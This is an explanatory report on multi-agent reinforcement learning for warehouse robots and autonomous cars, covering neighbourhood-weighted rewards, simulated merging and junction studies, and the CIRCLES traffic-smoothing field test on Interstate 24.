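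The comparison somewhat favours learning. CBS will find a solution if one exists and it has enough time, so its failures reflect the one-minute limit more than the layouts. The test also didn't include faster central planners such as LNS2. When CBS did succeed, its paths were shorter, with a median of 18 steps in the open-aisle warehouse compared with 22.5 for PPO.

Müller trained the policies with four robots, but PPO still had a high success rate with eight in the open-aisle warehouse. It failed completely only with more than seventeen robots, whereas CBS failed completely with more than thirteen.

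The robots did worse on new layouts. A PPO policy trained only on the production site solved an average of 34.3% of tasks across the four layouts, including the production site. Adding the fishbone warehouse to its training, without increasing the total amount of training, raised the average to 57.9%. Adding small maps designed to cause deadlocks lowered it to 9.7%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the exact numbers could change. Still, a company that rearranges its shelves should expect to retrain its robots.

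Müller also tried PPO in Plant Simulation, software for modelling factories. Up to four vehicles ran on single-lane tracks. They carried two kinds of product, each from its own source to its own processing station, and then took the finished products to a shared exit. Each vehicle earned 1 point for a finished delivery and 0.1 for each pickup or drop-off along the way. It lost 1 point for a collision and 0.01 per step for each idle station.

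Many of the trained policies kept the vehicles still. A vehicle loses 20 points over 1,000 steps if two stations are idle. The best score in the main search, with two vehicles, was not much better, at −16.9. The mean reward fell by another 18% when the number of vehicles rose from two to four.

The reward sizes help explain this. One collision carries the same penalty as 50 steps with both stations idle, so a vehicle that is still learning to drive can avoid many penalties by staying where it is. It then never makes the deliveries that would teach it to move. A smaller collision penalty early in training might get the vehicles moving, and the designer could raise it once they had learned to deliver.

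## Simulated traffic: cars that weigh their neighbours' progress

Suppose a driver in the slow lane sees a car coming down a ramp and can brake to make room. Braking would delay the driver by 2 seconds and each of two cars behind by 1 second, but it would save the merging car a 15-second wait at the end of the ramp. The group would save 11 seconds overall, while the driver who brakes would only lose time. Over many trips every driver is sometimes the one on the ramp, so everyone would be better off if they all made room, though each driver would do better still by leaving it to the others.

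Roundabouts and intersections add the danger of a crash. A car that enters a crowded junction as early as it can gains a few metres, but it may block the cars that need to leave, so that no car can move. A collision is bad for both cars, so a junction is partly like the corridor, where even a selfish robot does best to give way to one that won't stop. On a highway, by contrast, the car in the slow lane can often keep its speed and leave the merging car to adjust.

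### The neighbourhood reward

Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, trained populations of simulated cars to get through such places. Each car's individual reward consists of points for progress towards its destination and a bonus or penalty at the end of its trip. Their method, Coordinated Policy Optimization (CoPO), adds a neighbourhood reward, which is the average reward that cars within 10 metres are receiving at that moment. (As printed, the definition includes the car itself.) CoPO combines the two with the SVO formula, which uses an angle φ to weight the car's own reward by cos φ and the neighbourhood reward by sin φ.

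The neighbourhood changes at every step as cars move in and out of range. Peng and colleagues wanted this because two cars may compete for a gap and then queue without conflict a few seconds later, so a designer can't label them teammates or opponents in advance.

In a preliminary test on a simple roundabout, the researchers gave each car a random angle between 0° and 90° in every training episode and included it in the policy's input. They then ran the trained cars several times, setting all of them to the same angle in each run. The share of cars that reached their destinations peaked at an intermediate angle. It would be laborious to search for the best angle by hand on every road layout, so they had CoPO learn it.

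### Learning the angle

CoPO learns on two levels. On the lower level, the cars improve their driving with the mixed reward at the current angle. On the upper level, the program asks how a small change in the angle would alter the whole population's return:

effect of the angle on the population's return = (effect of the policy update on the population's return) × (effect of the angle on the policy update)

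The LIO robots that learned to pay each other used the same chain of effects to set their payments.

Suppose a car at an intersection waits instead of pushing in. Compared with its average choice there, waiting leaves the car 1 point worse off and its neighbours 3 points better off on average. The lower level scores waiting at −cos φ + 3 sin φ. This is −1 at 0°, so the car learns to push in, but it is positive above about 18.4°, so the car learns to wait. The upper level then raises the angle φ if waiting also increased the average reward of all the cars on the map, and lowers it if waiting helped the nearest cars but held up everyone further back.

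A car's population return counts the average reward of all cars on the road at each step while that car is there. With n cars present, this average is 1/n of their total reward, so the cars' shares add up to the total.

All the cars share one set of networks, but each new car gets an angle drawn from a bell curve, whose centre and width CoPO learns. The centre started at 0° and rose gradually during training, at a different speed on each layout, while the curve became narrower.

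### Five places to get stuck

The tests took place in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on five layouts:

- a two-lane roundabout with 40 cars
- an intersection without traffic lights, with 30 cars and U-turns allowed
- a tollgate with 40 cars, each of which must stop for 3 seconds
- a bottleneck with 20 cars
- a parking lot with 8 spaces and 10 cars, which can reverse to make room

A car failed if it crashed or left the road. Its wreck stayed in place for two seconds, and hitting a wreck also counted as a failure. New cars kept arriving, so one crash could quickly cause more. Each training run covered about 55 hours of traffic, and Peng and colleagues repeated every run with eight random seeds.

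Peng and colleagues compared CoPO with three other methods. In the first, selfish cars learned independently from their own reward. In the second, cars had the same reward and a critic that also took in the average state and actions of nearby cars. In the third, cars began training with a quarter of the traffic and worked up to the full amount. The table also includes three variants of CoPO that they used to find out which parts mattered. The figures are the percentage of cars that reached their destinations.

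| Training | Roundabout | Intersection | Tollgate | Bottleneck | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 70.8 | 60.5 | 82.9 | 72.4 | 61.1 |
| Selfish, wider critic | 64.3 | 67.7 | 81.1 | 67.4 | 54.0 |
| Selfish, growing traffic | 65.5 | 62.0 | 73.7 | 68.8 | 60.6 |
| **CoPO** | 73.7 | 79.0 | 86.1 | 79.7 | 65.0 |
| Angles fixed around 0° | 62.4 | 70.2 | 60.5 | 71.3 | 59.1 |
| Neighbourhood reward only | 65.7 | 66.8 | 57.3 | 71.6 | 6.3 |
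| Population average only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CoPO did best everywhere. Its lead over the next best method was largest, at 11 points, at the intersection, where cars constantly have to settle who goes first. The selfish cars there rushed into the middle and jammed it. At the roundabout the lead was only 3 points, less than the standard deviation across CoPO's runs.

Peng and colleagues also measured safety, as failures per episode, and efficiency, as successes minus failures per unit of time. The efficiency measure shows when a population succeeds only by driving very slowly. They reported both measures only on a relative scale. CoPO did best on both, with a substantial gain in safety, but about one car in five still failed at the intersection, far too many for a real road.

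The last row of the table shows the most severe case of the credit assignment problem. Cars that learned only from the average reward of all cars on the map never reached their destinations, because one car's steering barely changes an average over 20 or 40 cars. The neighbourhood reward works better because it covers only the few cars that each car can help or hinder.

The evidence that learning the angle helps is weaker than the evidence that having one does. In the fixed-angle variant, the angles stayed scattered around 0°, so about half the cars were slightly competitive. Peng and colleagues don't report a variant fixed at the angle that CoPO eventually reached, so a designer who guessed a sensible angle might have done as well.

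CoPO also handled unfamiliar drivers better in most places. When rule-based cars replaced a quarter of the traffic at the tollgate, the success rate fell from 83% to 44% with the selfish cars but stayed at 86% with CoPO. In the parking lot, however, replacing three quarters of the cars reduced the success rate to 39% with CoPO and only to 50% with the selfish cars.

### Making room for a human driver

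In CoPO's main tests, every car was learning. A second line of research put a few learning cars among simulated human drivers, whose behaviour the designer can't change. The main experiment in *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) simulated a highway with 4 autonomous cars, 20 human-driven cars and another car trying to merge from a ramp. No car could stop, so a car that failed to merge hit the barrier at the end of the ramp.

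Two standard formulas from traffic research controlled the simulated human drivers. One sets a car's acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The other permits a lane change if the driver benefits enough and the car behind doesn't have to brake too hard. The autonomous cars chose from five actions: change lane left, change lane right, speed up, slow down, or carry on.

Each autonomous car's reward had three parts:

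reward = cos φ × own driving + sin φ × (sin θ × other autonomous cars + cos θ × human-driven cars)

The angle φ sets how altruistic a car is overall, and θ divides that altruism between autonomous cars and human drivers. Toghi and colleagues set θ at 45° in the main comparison so that neither group had an advantage. More distant human drivers counted for less. The altruistic part of the reward also included a bonus when the merging car managed to merge.

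When a human driver was merging, most merges failed if the autonomous cars were selfish or altruistic only towards each other. When they were altruistic towards human drivers too, only 12.2% failed. The autonomous car nearest the merging point learned to slow down and move left, let the merging car in, and then move back to the right when a human driver blocked its new lane. The other autonomous cars sped up to make space.

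One considerate car couldn't do this alone:

| Autonomous cars | Failed merges | Episodes with a crash | Average distance travelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One altruistic, the rest selfish | 74.4% | 74.5% | 268.5 m |
| All altruistic | 12.2% | 12.8% | 334.4 m |

Toghi and colleagues designed the scenario so that success required all four cars to cooperate. The table confirms that the design worked, but it doesn't show that highway merges in general need four cooperating cars.

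They also trained cars at many angles between 0° and 90° and counted crashes and failed merges. An intermediate angle worked best. At 0° a car gets no reward for making room, and at 90° it gets none for its own driving.

The bonus for a successful merge complicates the comparison. Toghi and colleagues report that it had about ten times as much influence on training as the other terms. Selfish cars received none of it, because it is multiplied by sin φ, which is zero for them. Much of the improvement may therefore come from rewarding one specific event, and less from a general concern for other vehicles' progress.

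*Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (Toghi, Valiente and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment without such a bonus. It added up the other cars' driving rewards and assumed that every human driver was selfish. The merging car usually crashed after about 220 metres or got stuck on the ramp when the autonomous cars were selfish, but travelled about 450 metres when they were altruistic, at 45°. So the effect doesn't depend entirely on the bonus.

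### Rough drivers and polite ones

In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) varied how the human drivers behaved. Aggressive drivers kept half a second behind the car in front and ignored how their lane changes affected others. Conservative drivers kept three seconds behind and gave that effect full weight. The researchers also added a safety check that replaced any action likely to lead to an imminent collision.

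The more aggressive the human drivers were, the more altruism improved safety and the distance travelled, presumably because polite drivers would have let the merging car in anyway.

Autonomous cars trained among conservative human drivers did badly among aggressive ones, probably because they had learned to rely on humans to make room. Cars trained among moderate drivers or a mixture adapted best. Designers should therefore be wary of deploying cars where drivers are less courteous than those the cars were tested with.

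These experiments mainly looked at how learning cars on the highway make room for a human driver on the ramp. Poots (2024), in *RACE-SM*, put the learning car on the ramp and human drivers on the highway. Its own reward favoured speed without closing in on the car ahead. The reward for its neighbours favoured merging into the middle of a large gap, no slower than the car behind. Poots tested three angles, with 100 merges each:

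| | 0° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Merges that made someone brake hard | 9 | 2 | 7 |
| Merges badly placed in the gap | 19 | 6 | 36 |
| Average speed when merging | 21.4 m/s | 24.1 m/s | 24.7 m/s |

The middle angle again did best overall. With only 100 merges per angle, the difference between 2 and 7 cases of hard braking could easily be chance, but the difference in gap placement is clear. At 90°, the car often merged too fast for the vehicle ahead and then had to brake.

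### Why 45° means different things

The same angle can describe very different cars, because some researchers average the other vehicles' rewards and others add them up. CoPO takes an average. Toghi and colleagues used a plain sum in their earlier experiment, while their later one and the work of Valiente and colleagues used a distance-weighted sum. These studies therefore don't establish that a car should be set at about 45°.

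Summing over neighbours gives each one a weight of tan φ relative to the car's own, while averaging divides that weight by the number of neighbours. With φ at 45° and ten neighbours, each neighbour counts as much as the car itself under a sum and a tenth as much under an average.

| Neighbours | Weight of each at 45°, sum | Weight of each at 45°, average | Angle at which the average matches the sum |
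|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 45° |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 76° |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 84° |

Whether a car adds up or averages its neighbours' rewards can reverse its decision. In the merging example, braking delays the driver by 2 seconds and saves the others 13 in total. With ten cars nearby, a car at 45° that adds up their rewards compares 13 with 2 and brakes, while one that averages them compares 1.3 with 2 and drives on. The first would brake at any angle above about 9°, the second only above about 57°.

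Summing the neighbours' progress at 45° produces a team reward for all the cars in view, although the angle looks like a compromise between selfishness and altruism. A sum also reduces the relative weight on a car's own progress as traffic gets denser, whereas an average keeps the total weight on others constant and gives each neighbour a smaller share. Geng and Chen's snow-clearing robots had a similar problem because their formula didn't divide by the number of other robots. The finding that an intermediate setting works best may well hold across these studies, but the angle can't be copied from one to another.

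Another objection, from *SocialDriveGen* (2025), is that one angle can't distinguish a reckless driver from a selfish one. A reckless driver cares little about anyone's safety, including their own, while a selfish driver cares a lot about their own and little about other people's. An angle can't represent low concern for both, because its sine and cosine can't both be close to zero. Using one angle also assumes that a car knows what counts as progress for its neighbours, but a driver usually can't see where another car is going.

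### Learned driving in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have more recently questioned both the angle and the need for concern about others. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) dropped the angle in *COIN*, where each car maximises its own return plus the average reward of all the cars on the road. CoPO's cars had learned nothing when trained on that average alone. In COIN, a central critic estimates how good the situation is for everyone, and the program subtracts an estimate that ignores the individual car's action. The remainder shows whether that action helped, much as a difference reward does. COIN was safer and more efficient than earlier learning methods at simulated intersections, roundabouts and bottlenecks.

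Crashes, which made up many of the failures in CoPO's tests, may be preventable without making cars weigh their neighbours' progress. *Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2025) added constraints that use an approximate model of a car's motion to keep it out of unsafe states. Almost 100% of the cars succeeded in MetaDrive's merging, intersection, roundabout, bottleneck and tollgate scenarios from the beginning of training. The method outperformed CoPO and other methods.

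The largest driving simulations now use self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the cars and learn from vast amounts of traffic. One such system, Gigaflow, drove more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, trained cars in a similar way on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Nothing in a car's reward depends on another car's progress. It earns 0.25 points for each waypoint, and for hitting another vehicle it loses

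C × (1 + 0.1 × speed in metres per second)

C is a random number between 0 and 1 that each car draws at the start of an episode. In a crash at 10 metres per second, a car with C at 1 loses 2 points, as much as it earns from eight waypoints, while a car with C at 0.1 loses less than it earns from one waypoint. Training therefore includes both careful and reckless drivers.

Some yielding emerged from this purely individual reward. Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 117 stop-sign violations. In 62% of them there was nobody to yield to, and in 24% the car did yield, but stopped before or after the sign. In the remaining 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The penalty for crashing seems to teach a car most of what it needs at a junction, but it doesn't resolve every standoff. When a car pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming one, sometimes both braked and stayed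 where they were. These cars also drove much worse than Gigaflow's, scoring 17 to 30 on three benchmarks where Gigaflow scored 92 to 99, so Gigaflow may handle such cases better.

Adjustable rewards have become common in self-play, but they usually adjust a car's own priorities. The network in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) takes ten reward weights as input and learns a continuous range of driving styles. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) varies the weights during training, then fixes them at a "careful-driver" setting when the policy is used. In *CounterPlay* (2026), a program rewinds a drive to an earlier moment and reruns it with the same policy in a more cautious or more aggressive style.

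Valiente and colleagues point out that a driver can be cautious for entirely selfish reasons, so a careful car isn't necessarily considerate. In the slow lane beside the ramp, a careful car might keep a perfect distance from the car ahead and never open a gap for a merging car.

Two other experiments suggest that social rewards are still useful. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) trained agents for a game between a pedestrian and a vehicle. Agents rewarded only for the task did worse than agents also rewarded for being predictable, aligning with the other side's values and recognising who had the advantage. Successful pairs had complementary social value orientations (SVOs), which fits the earlier finding that robots in a corridor need to differ.

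In the second experiment, from *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025), cars chose between a short road without priority and a slightly longer one with it. They found the best division of traffic sooner when their reward included their effect on the other cars. Changing how much this effect counted in the reward did not change which outcomes were stable.

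### Can other drivers exploit a car that yields?

If a car always makes room, other drivers may learn to push in front of it. Valiente and colleagues warn that overly cautious cars are vulnerable to aggressive drivers, particularly at intersections, and can cause congestion.

Their simulations can't show how serious this is, because the human drivers in them follow fixed formulas and never learn that a certain make of car always brakes. CoPO's cars learn, but they share one network, so a habit of pushing in would spread to the cars that suffer from it. Testing for exploitation would require drivers who learn separately and can recognise a considerate car.

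One reply is that a car with a moderate angle doesn't always yield. If it counts everyone's time equally, it will give up 2 seconds to save others 13, but not to save a queue-jumper 1. This works against drivers who ask for room, but not against those who force their way in, since any car that wants to avoid a crash has to brake. A selfish car would brake too, so making cars less altruistic would give little protection against them.

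A car could also estimate each driver's SVO from how they move, as Schwarting and colleagues' software did, and stop making room for selfish drivers. Valiente and colleagues doubt that this is always feasible, because two cars may meet for only a few seconds. Retaliation does little to deter selfish driving if the drivers never meet again, and deliberately closing a gap on someone is dangerous. Training among rough drivers seems more practical, since it at least teaches a car not to expect others to return its favours.

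Passengers may also object to paying for a car that gives up their time for others. Toghi and colleagues considered a similar complaint, that a whole line of cars slows down for the sake of one. They found that both autonomous and human-driven cars travelled further on average when the autonomous cars were altruistic. The delay faded as it passed back through the traffic because the gaps between cars could shrink and grow. But selfish behaviour in that simulation usually ended with a car hitting the barrier, so altruism was compared with an unusually bad alternative. The car that makes the gap may also be worse off even if cars travel further on average.

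In Poots's test, the car at 45° merged faster than the selfish one, so consideration doesn't always slow a car down. Full altruism is harder to defend to a passenger because it gives their journey no weight. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) calls it more realistic for autonomous cars to weigh their own delay against the burden they place on everyone else.

Individual buyers face the same dilemma as the separate owners of the robots in the aisle, even if the considerate setting puts their own car at only a small disadvantage. A single considerate car may also achieve very little, as the 74.4% failure rate suggests. A fleet operator has more reason to choose the setting, because the cars that benefit are often its own. A regulator could also require it in every car.

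## One hundred cars on a Tennessee highway: a field test in real traffic

In November 2022, about 100 cars with an experimental cruise control joined the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of university researchers working with carmakers, wanted to see whether a few cars could smooth the traffic for everyone around them. Nearly all of the cars ran a policy the team had trained by reinforcement learning, whose reward counted the fuel used by the drivers behind as well as by the car itself.

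### Why smooth traffic is a public good

In dense traffic, one driver brakes slightly, the next reacts late and brakes harder, and a few cars back somebody stops. The stop then travels backwards along the road as each driver reaches it, halts and speeds up again. These stop-and-go waves can form without an accident or bottleneck. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment with about 20 cars on a circular track, where a wave formed within 93 seconds. One car then switched to automatic speed control and damped the wave. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), the wave came back when that car returned to human driving.

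The single car on the track cut everyone's fuel use by 20 to 40%, but fuel savings on a highway would probably be smaller. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026) note in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* that the track experiments had about seven waves per mile, roughly ten times as many as real roads.

A car damps a wave by leaving a larger gap and holding a steadier speed. When the car ahead brakes, the controlled car can let the gap shrink and slow down gently. By the time it has used up the gap, the traffic ahead may be moving again. The drivers behind have a steadier car to follow, so they save fuel without doing anything. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the team, said in Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) that the benefits reach every vehicle on the road.

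The driver who leaves the gap bears most of the nuisance. Ji and colleagues report that in earlier field experiments, other drivers cut into the gaps and impatient drivers behind tailgated. At 20 metres per second (45 mph), an extra 60 metres puts a car three seconds further back, and every car that cuts in and stays there adds another second or two.

Suppose that when one driver damps a wave, each of 25 cars, including the driver's own, saves one cent's worth of fuel, but the driver would pay ten cents to avoid the nuisance. The group as a whole gains 15 cents, even though the driver loses nine. If all 25 drivers took turns, each would save 25 cents over 25 waves and put up with the nuisance once. But each would do better still by leaving the damping to the others.

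### A simulator made from recorded drives

Detailed simulators of whole highways run slowly and need careful calibration. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler simulator with a single lane. The front car replays a drive that an instrumented car recorded on I-24. One learning car and 24 simulated human drivers travel behind it. The simulated drivers follow a standard formula, which the researchers tuned so that waves grow at speeds below 18 metres per second (40 mph). The researchers trained the learning car on 50-second pieces of four recordings with many waves and tested it on six others. Training took about six hours on 90 processors.

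In this version, the policy chose the car's acceleration once a second. It observed:

- its own speed, now and over the last half second
- the speed of the car ahead and the gap to it
- the smallest and largest gaps allowed
- target speeds for its own position and for points 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead

The target speeds came from a central program called the Speed Planner. The planner used in the field combined a commercial traffic feed with reports that the controlled cars sent every second (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles*). The commercial feed gave average speeds for stretches of about half a mile and was roughly three minutes old. It could show that there was congestion ahead of a car, but not exactly when the next wave would arrive.

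### Whose fuel the reward counts

Lichtlé and colleagues used this reward at each step:

reward = −0.06 × average fuel use of 25 cars − 0.02 × acceleration² − 0.6 (if the gap is outside the allowed range) − 0.005 × time gap

The 25 cars are the controlled car and the 24 human-driven cars behind it. Each follower's fuel counts as much as the controlled car's own, so this term is a team reward for the whole line. This weighting corresponds to an SVO of 45° for a car that adds up its neighbours' rewards. The designers fixed it, whereas CoPO's simulated cars learned theirs. The other three terms concern only the controlled car.

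In the example with the cents, the car would damp the wave even if it gave the followers' cents less than equal weight. The driver loses nine cents and the followers together gain 24, so each follower's cent needs only more than 9/24, or 0.375, of the weight of the driver's.

The team's first reward counted only the car's own fuel use. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) lists five versions of the reward and how each did in simulation. "Mpg" is miles per gallon across all the cars.

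| Version | Fuel counted | Main changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The car's own | – | Crashes and very large gaps |
| 2 | The car's own | Penalty for gaps outside a set range | Still crashes; overall fuel use no better |
| 3 | The car's and 24 followers' | Longer planning horizon; recent speeds of the car ahead | No crashes; mpg up 20%; gap always at the maximum |
| 4 | The same | Penalty that grows with the gap; target speeds | Reasonable gaps; mpg up 23% |
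| 5 (used on the road) | The average for the line | Works through the car's own cruise control | Reasonable gaps; mpg up 23% |

In the second version, some controlled cars saved fuel, but the traffic as a whole saved none. Results improved greatly when the reward counted the followers' fuel, but the team lengthened the horizon and added observations at the same time, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the collective reward.

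A reward for saving fuel also needs something to stop the car from falling too far behind the one ahead, because a car uses the least fuel when it stands still. The gradual penalty on the time gap is mild. At 20 metres per second, it rises from 0.015 to 0.025 per step when the gap widens from 60 to 100 metres. The firm limit is 120 metres or the distance the car covers in six seconds, whichever is larger. Beyond that, the car incurs the 0.6 penalty and a separate program takes over and accelerates. Another program brakes if the gap becomes too small, and keeps at least 30 metres between two cars that are both travelling at 30 metres per second. The 0.6 penalty applies whether the gap is too large or too small, so that the policy doesn't come to rely on these programs.

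For the version that went on the road, the reward was

reward = 1 − c₁ × acceleration² − c₂ × (speed − target speed)² − c₃ × average fuel use of the line − c₄ (if the gap is outside the allowed range)

The reward no longer includes the gradual gap penalty. A car can open a very large gap only by driving more slowly than the traffic for some time, which the target-speed term discourages when the target is close to the speed of the traffic.

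### One learner at a time

Only one car in each simulated line learned. The main practical reason was probably speed, since the simulator ran fast because it contained so little. The simulated human drivers followed a fixed formula, so the team also avoided much of the credit assignment problem that groups of learning robots face, as well as an environment that changes as other robots learn.

The simplification is reasonable when controlled cars are rare. If 4% of cars are controlled, an average of 24 human drivers separate one from the next. Lichtlé and colleagues put eight copies of the trained policy into a line of 200 cars, and the traffic became smoother after each one, although the copies had never trained together. They leave multi-agent learning to future work, as a way to make the cars cope with each other and perhaps cooperate.

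Some members of the team had tried this approach earlier in a detailed simulation of a California freeway. With 10% of the cars learning together, average fuel use fell by 25% with no reduction in traffic flow.

On I-24, the controlled cars all ran copies of a network that no longer changed. No car could learn that it did better by letting the next controlled car keep the gap instead, so free-riding among them could not develop.

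### Savings in simulation

The table shows how much the acceleration-based controller raised miles per gallon across 200 simulated cars, for three of the six test recordings.

| Recording | 4% controlled, no lane changes | 4% controlled, lane changes | 10% controlled, lane changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free-flowing) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 8.4% |
| 5 (sharp changes of speed) | 17.1% | 8.4% | 15.8% |
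| 6 (many waves) | 20.0% | 15.4% | 18.6% |

Lichtlé and colleagues describe the 15.4% gain in miles per gallon as a cut in energy use of over 15%, but it works out to about 13.3% less fuel per mile. Traffic flow fell by 5% in that case.

Cut-ins halved the benefit on recording 5, but they didn't always hurt. Traffic flowed best when simulated drivers could fill the gaps, so a cut-in that annoys the driver of the controlled car can help everyone else.

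Jang and colleagues tested the version for the road separately, again with 4% of the cars controlled. The ranges come from two versions of the Speed Planner.

| Simulated traffic | Fuel saved | Flow of traffic | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 2.9% | +14.7% | +9.2% |
| Stop-and-go waves | 17.5 to 23.0% | +1.7 to +2.8% | −2.1 to −2.3% |
| Free-flowing | About 0 | +1.5 to +1.6% | +0.3 to +0.4% |

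These figures come from very few recordings. In another congested simulation, miles per gallon rose by 9.1%. The fuel saving varies too much with traffic for a single percentage to summarize the controller's effect.

The final controller used two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph and one for speeds above. On an open road, the low-speed network saved at least a quarter of the fuel by slowing traffic by more than a quarter. Few drivers would accept that, so the team had the controller switch to the other network at 60 mph.

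A controller didn't have to be learned to be useful. In the same simulations, the best hand-designed controllers cut fuel use by up to 14.9% in waves and 4.9% at the bottleneck, where they beat the learned controller. *Traffic Smoothing Using Explicit Local Controllers* reports that one car with a hand-designed controller also damped waves in real traffic during the Nashville test.

### From the simulator to the road

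The fleet included cars from Nissan, Toyota and Cadillac, which differed in the sensor data and controls they made available. The team had the policy operate the cars' existing adaptive cruise control, because direct control of acceleration would have limited the test to a few cars. Adaptive cruise control follows the car ahead at a chosen distance without exceeding a chosen speed. The policy could change the speed setting and pick one of three following gaps, of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 seconds. To open a larger gap, it had to set a speed below the traffic's.

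This kept the manufacturer's own safety functions in place but made control less precise. The policy also no longer received the gap to the car ahead as an input, only whether there was one within about 80 metres. The reward could still penalise bad gaps because it was needed only during training, when the simulator provided the distance.

After complaints about comfort during test drives, the team also limited the speed setting to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and always between 20 and 73 mph. In traffic slower than 20 mph, the policy therefore couldn't use the speed setting to hold the car back.

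The controller was meant to work only westbound, the direction of the morning congestion. The first version checked whether the car's latitude was increasing to determine its direction, but this failed when cars stood still and their GPS readings fluctuated. The final version compared the car's last ten positions with a map.

The test week shows how much of a deployment has nothing to do with the reward:

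| Day | Main fleet | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | Over 80 cars on standard cruise control | Five cars testing the learned controller responded late and received only default target speeds |
| Tuesday | None, because of bad weather | Eight cars tested fixes |
| Wednesday | Over 80 cars with the learned controller | Speed Planner offline for about ten minutes; some eastbound stretches counted as westbound |
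| Thursday | Over 80 cars with the learned controller | Speed Planner slow or not responding |
| Friday | 100 cars with the learned controller | None listed |

Losing the Speed Planner may not have mattered much. In simulation on recording 6, the acceleration-based controller raised miles per gallon by 16.9% without the planner and by 20.0% with it.

### What the cameras recorded

A 4.2-mile stretch of the highway has 276 cameras, and software used their video to trace each vehicle's path. The researchers estimated fuel use from each vehicle's type, speed and acceleration and from the slope of the road. They couldn't measure the total fuel saving, because nobody knows how the same traffic would have moved without the controlled cars.

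The researchers instead looked at each vehicle's distance behind the nearest active controlled car, using data from 7 to 9 a.m. on Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. Closer vehicles used less fuel on average and varied less in speed. In slower traffic on Friday, a combined measure of the spread in speed and acceleration was 10.2 for vehicles within 300 metres behind a controlled car and 14.4 for those 300 to 600 metres behind.

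Successful smoothing would produce this pattern, but other explanations are possible. Vehicles close behind a controlled car also drove more slowly, and the researchers measured fuel per unit of time. A slower car can burn less fuel per second without burning less per mile. Cars also bunch up in dense traffic, so the vehicles close behind may have been in different conditions from the start.

Speeds also varied less on Friday than on Monday or Tuesday. This is weaker evidence because traffic differs from day to day and Tuesday had bad weather. Jang and colleagues reject comparisons between days as a way to measure energy savings and call their findings preliminary.

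The controlled cars were probably rarer than in the simulations, too. They accounted for about 1% of the week's data points, though their share was higher at the busiest times.

Ji and colleagues' review of earlier work claims a larger benefit, a 12 to 16% cut in carbon dioxide based on the field data. It cites the journal version of the study, *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening* (2025). The 2024 version gives no percentage for the field test, and the missing comparison makes any such figure uncertain.

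Ji and colleagues' own analysis helps check whether savings of that size are plausible. They used the same cameras to study 40 weekday mornings in 2024 and reconstructed over 500,000 drives from the measured speeds. For each drive, they calculated a smoother one with the same start, finish and travel time that never overtook the original or fell more than a set distance behind it. With a limit of 0.1 miles (160 metres), the smoother drive would have cut a passenger car's carbon dioxide emissions by 10 to 14% on average, depending on the lane. With a limit of 32 metres, it would have cut them by 6 to 11%.

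The daily average ranged from 2.5 to 17.5% and was lowest when an incident had closed several lanes and the waves were severe. These are the savings possible when the whole drive is known in advance. A real controller would save less because it could not know what was still to come. But the calculation also left out any savings for the cars behind.

### Would owners switch it on?

On I-24, the researchers wrote the reward, supplied the cars and trained 170 recruited drivers, who drove loops in assigned lanes. The test shows that ordinary cars can run a policy with a collective reward in real traffic. It provides very little evidence on whether separate owners would choose such a policy, because no driver had to let others go ahead on their own commute.

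The controller does give an owner one selfish benefit, better fuel economy. With the third version, the controlled car's miles per gallon rose by 27%, compared with 20% for the whole line. The main sacrifice is therefore the nuisance of the gap, which has little weight in the reward. An owner benefits overall only if the fuel saving outweighs that nuisance.

The fuel saving is small for a commuter. Ten congested miles at 35 miles per gallon take about 0.29 gallons, so a 10% saving at $3.50 a gallon is worth about ten cents. Ji and colleagues put the potential saving for heavy trucks at 26 to 32%, compared with about 11% for a passenger car, and consider truck operators plausible early adopters. A haulage company might use such a controller just to cut its own fuel bill, and the drivers behind its trucks would also benefit.

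That reason gets weaker as more vehicles join in. In the simulated line of 200 cars, the first controlled car met the largest waves, and controlled cars further back opened smaller gaps because traffic was already smoother. An owner on a road full of smoothing trucks would gain little from switching on a controller and could enjoy the smooth traffic without one. Fuel savings might therefore persuade the first owners but not the later ones.

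Carmakers could make smoothing the default, but Lee and colleagues observe that commercial cruise controls are designed mostly for safety and comfort, with little attention to traffic flow. A road authority could also decide for owners. In *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves*, Shen, Dai and colleagues (2025) simulated an authority that sets the preferred speed of connected cars according to how crowded the road is. This made traffic on a circular road faster and smoother. But the simulated cars obeyed automatically, so the study doesn't show whether real owners would accept the rule.

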